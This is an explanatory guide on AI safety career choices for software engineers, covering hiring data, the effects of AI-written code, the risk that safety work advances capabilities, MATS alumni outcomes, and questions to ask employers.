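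Job postings show that employers want software engineers. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek counted the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026. Software engineering appeared in 20.7% of all postings and 39.2% of those at AI companies. Nearly half of the software engineering jobs also called for research skills, and about 30% called for information security skills. These figures don't show how many suitable people applied, so they can't establish whether engineers are scarce.

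Beginners have far fewer options. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs of all kinds open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 postings gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years. The Java engineer would meet that requirement, but might still look like a beginner to someone hiring for research.

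*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* estimates that as many as 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs in 2026. An engineer applying for a junior research job competes with many of them, but would probably face fewer when applying to maintain evaluation software, since most fellowships train people for research.

The Effective Altruism Forum guide gives its author's estimate of the chance of getting a job after BlueDot's course, which is around 30%. BlueDot's own figure is a little lower, with 25% of graduates finding "impactful roles" within six months. That figure covers all its courses and may include jobs outside technical safety. Like the results from ARENA and TARA, it has no comparison group.

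### When AI writes most of the code

Infobae reported in October 2026, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, and this changes which engineers are useful. The figure doesn't mean Anthropic needs 90% fewer engineers, because the amount of code has grown enormously and much of it might never have existed without AI.

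The employers Teichman interviewed had already noticed that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools, because these engineers could tell when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI gave them, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to choose good research questions. The interviews took place nearly a year before the period in Anthropic's filing, so the change may come sooner than the employers expected.

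Employers were still looking for engineers in mid-2026. Anthropic advertised its alignment job on 30 June with a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, and Google DeepMind posted its own three weeks later. The UK institute invited both junior and senior engineers to apply for the Inspect job. Teichman's interviews also identified navigating a large codebase as an essential skill that candidates often lacked. A backend engineer with five years' experience has probably had plenty of practice at this.

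AI also makes projects easier to produce, so they are less convincing as proof that someone can program. In 2026, BlueDot published *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (vibe-coding means having AI write the code from plain-language instructions). A replication that took a few hundred hours in 2022 might now take far less. The engineer can still show judgement by choosing a sensible experiment, catching the AI's mistakes and explaining what the result means, which is a good reason to follow BlueDot's advice about the write-up.

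Employers have reason to check that applicants understand what they submit, since one recruiter interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés. Engineers who build their projects with AI should also practise programming without it, because many coding interviews require this, according to the Effective Altruism Forum guide.

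## Choosing work that reduces risk instead of adding to it

AISafety.info says in its machine learning entry that a lot of the available work probably increases existential risk, and it warns engineers against staying in such work with a vague plan to switch later. The advisers disagree more about whether a job is worth taking than about anything else.

### How safety work can make AI more powerful

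An engineer on a safety team might write code that stops training runs from crashing, so the team can do more experiments. Colleagues training the company's next model could use the same code. Research findings can spread further, because other companies read them too.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted money and competitors. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared it to steering a plane, since passengers who trust the plane to land where they want will then want a faster engine. But Kidd is undecided about whether this technique sped up AI development unnecessarily,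 because someone else would probably have developed it soon, and some safety research only became possible with the better models that followed.

If all safety work adds something to capabilities, the amount matters. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), training bigger models on more data probably speeds up progress the most. Better model designs, algorithms and data may also matter a lot, while adapting a finished model or building applications on it matters less. That last claim is probably out of date, because it comes from an August 2024 revision and companies have since made large gains by applying reinforcement learning after the initial training.

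For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether people worried about AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. One was most wary of work that makes large models more efficient to train, especially if the results become public. The same expert was much less worried about applying machine learning to real-world problems, and told students to pick whatever project would teach them most. By this standard, detecting fraud for a bank is fine. An engineer can apply this test more easily than AISafety.info's rule that industry work must definitely not advance capabilities, because almost no machine learning job is certain to meet that rule.

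### AISafety.info's two views of company safety teams

The machine learning entry's advice to move to a company's alignment team is hard to reconcile with AISafety.info's newer career page. That page warns readers about industry "safety" teams because their work often leaks to the rest of the company, improves the AI itself and so causes harm.

Both pieces of advice could be right. Someone who already trains more powerful models would probably do less harm on the alignment team, even if some of the work leaked, while someone outside the company has other options and may do better to stay out. But AISafety.info doesn't draw this distinction or give examples of leaks. The career page also lists industry safety teams among the places where alignment researchers work.

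AISafety.info gives no source for its claim that DeepMind tends to let people switch to alignment, and Google DeepMind doesn't seem to publish how many people switch. The claim is therefore hard to check, and isn't a good enough reason to accept a capabilities job there. One of the anonymous experts recommends asking any AI company about its safety teams before accepting a capabilities role, and thinks people can often shift their work at least partly towards safety. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for different jobs.

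### 80,000 Hours on the leading AI companies

80,000 Hours thinks some roles at these companies are among the best for reducing risk, particularly safety research and engineering, and security work that keeps others from stealing the models. But it believes the vast majority of jobs there mainly speed up progress. It advises people to avoid those jobs, including engineering work on more powerful models, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed.

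Koehler (2024), which announced the revision, explained that events in the year after the first version had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. One example was OpenAI's superalignment team. Several senior people left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team hadn't received computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised, and OpenAI then dissolved it.

This advice is hard to combine with 80,000 Hours' career review, which recommends the leading companies as places to learn. The review links to the article, but the article advises against most of the jobs where an engineer would learn to train large models. 80,000 Hours is wary of taking a somewhat harmful job to do more good later, but doesn't rule it out.

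Some of the disagreement is about whether speeding up AI is bad at all. If companies slow down now while the world keeps making more chips, progress could be faster and more dangerous when they speed up again. It might also help if an unusually careful company stayed ahead of the others. 80,000 Hours takes both arguments seriously, but one of its experts calls people who act on such views "extremely irresponsible".

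Another expert gives an example, with invented numbers, of how speeding up AI development could do harm. In the example, humanity would survive for five years after building human-level AI, and some alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without such AI or 10 years with it. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need to have done ten years of work on the other half beforehand. Building the AI a year earlier would leave them a year short. Nobody knows how much alignment work has to happen in advance.

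### Whether one more engineer matters

80,000 Hours isn't very convinced when people defend taking a capabilities job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. A company that chooses one applicant probably expects that person to do better work than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent.

One of the anonymous experts still thinks the harm is small. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. If one more person added 1/6,000 of a year's progress, that would be about an hour and a half. But an engineer at a leading company could matter a hundred times as much as the average author, which would make it six days for each year of work. Another expert thinks top researchers and engineers account for a large share of all progress, which would make this argument weakest for the people these companies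 most want to hire.

Better evidence would include how long these jobs stay open and how much weaker the second-choice candidate usually is, which the companies know but outsiders mostly don't. The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. If hundreds of people apply for one, someone else would probably do that work too, so an engineer who uses this argument to excuse a capabilities job can't ignore it when estimating how much good a safety job would do.

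### Learning and influence from inside

The expert most positive about learning at AI companies thinks the skills people gain there early in their careers probably do more good than their junior work does harm. Another expert would agree only if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading about it. The second expert can imagine someone joining a company to learn, making friends there, coming to admire the technology and eventually deciding the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

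Money can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours points out that companies often reward people for staying, and that some find it hard to leave when they think they should. Governments and independent evaluators might also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company, so taking a job there to build a safety career could make some safety jobs harder to get.

Engineers are unlikely to have much influence over the companies they join. 80,000 Hours says changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, and one expert would support joining a capabilities team to lobby for safety only if the role were very senior. But companies do affect each other. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on handling dangerous capabilities influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. It would be useful to know how often staff objections have changed commercially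 important decisions.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes deciding to join Anthropic in late 2025, after almost seven years of researching AI risk at a large funder. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world overall, but that the technology it and its competitors are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent. Before starting, Carlsmith and the company agreed that only writing about work done there would need its approval.

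Most engineers would have less bargaining power than Carlsmith. But he had also published detailed views on AI before joining, and an engineer can do something similar by writing down what they believe and what would make them quit. It would then be harder for them to change their mind without noticing.

An engineer who plans to learn first and switch later may also have less time than they think. In an interview that Qureshi summarised in 2026, 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd argued that AI could take over AI research and development within a few years. If he is right, someone who spends five years learning at a company could finish after the most important safety work is over.

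### Where people from a safety program went

The plan to learn first and switch later would be easier to judge if we knew how many people who try it actually switch. The best available figures don't measure this, because they come from MATS, whose participants started out in safety research.

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS also reported two others working on capabilities who replied too late to be counted. Even these three people don't seem to find the two categories easy to separate. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third was at a startup incubator, working on "AI safety-boosting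 startups".

When it opened applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. That leaves about 90 of the 446 people it had trained by then, and MATS didn't say how many of them worked on capabilities. At least half of the 123 respondents to a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 worked at AI safety organisations, and the share was above 80% in some of the groups it had trained. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Alumni who have gone into capabilities work might be especially reluctant to tell a safety program.

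These figures suggest that MATS isn't mainly training people for capabilities teams. But their count of safety work presumably includes safety teams at AI companies, so they are less reassuring to someone who accepts the career page's warning.

### Working elsewhere, or donating

80,000 Hours lists several alternatives with less risk of doing harm:

- **Government institutes**, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do both research and policy work. They can't match company salaries, so an engineer willing to earn less may be especially useful to them.
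- **Nonprofits** such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research focus on safety, but many are hard to join. In MATS's late-2025 interviews, a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers was a major reason.
- **Universities** generally pay less than industry, but one anonymous expert thinks most academic machine learning does little to bring advanced AI closer.
- **Companies that use AI without advancing it**, for example in medicine, let engineers build machine learning skills and sometimes do good directly.

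Engineers outside the leading companies usually can't study the internal workings of the newest models. How much this matters depends on the research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people do excellent interpretability work on openly available models that are a little behind the newest ones, while research on supervising stronger AI systems with weaker ones benefits more from the latest models.

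Engineers can also keep an ordinary job and donate. AISafety.info's software entry says this "can still be highly valuable", but 80,000 Hours' 2022 review of software engineering judged that even highly paid engineers would probably do more good by working on a problem directly. The case for direct work may get stronger. A commenter on the 2026 post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects Anthropic donors to give AI safety much more money very soon, which would leave the field short of good people and projects to spend it on.

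But the comparison with direct work assumes that an engineer can get a direct job, and many can't. Small projects can also lack funding even when the field has plenty of money. AISafety.info's own funding appeal described a team operating on half its usual spending. A few well-paid engineers could together cover the missing $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year. For an engineer who has no safety job offer but knows of a good project like this, donating seems better than taking a capabilities job in the hope of switching later.

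### Questions to ask before accepting

An engineer can put most of these questions to an employer, and the first two also work for an open-source project such as EleutherAI's:

- **Who else will use my work, and for what?** If it will make large models cheaper or faster to train, there should be a clear benefit to safety that justifies it.
- **What do you publish?** It helps to ask separately about safety findings and about methods that make models more capable. Some of the anonymous experts think the second kind should stay private.
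- **How many people moved from capabilities to alignment last year, and how many went the other way?** At Google DeepMind, this would test AISafety.info's claim.
- **How much computing power did the safety team ask for, and how much did it get?** OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team shows why the second number matters.
- **When did safety last cost the company something?** 80,000 Hours recommends looking for expensive actions instead of relying on public statements or what employees believe.
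- **What could I say publicly, both now and after leaving?** Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.
- **What would make me leave, and could I afford to?** Only the engineer can answer this one. Setting a date for moving to safety work, and saving enough to quit if the move falls through, would turn a vague plan into a real one.
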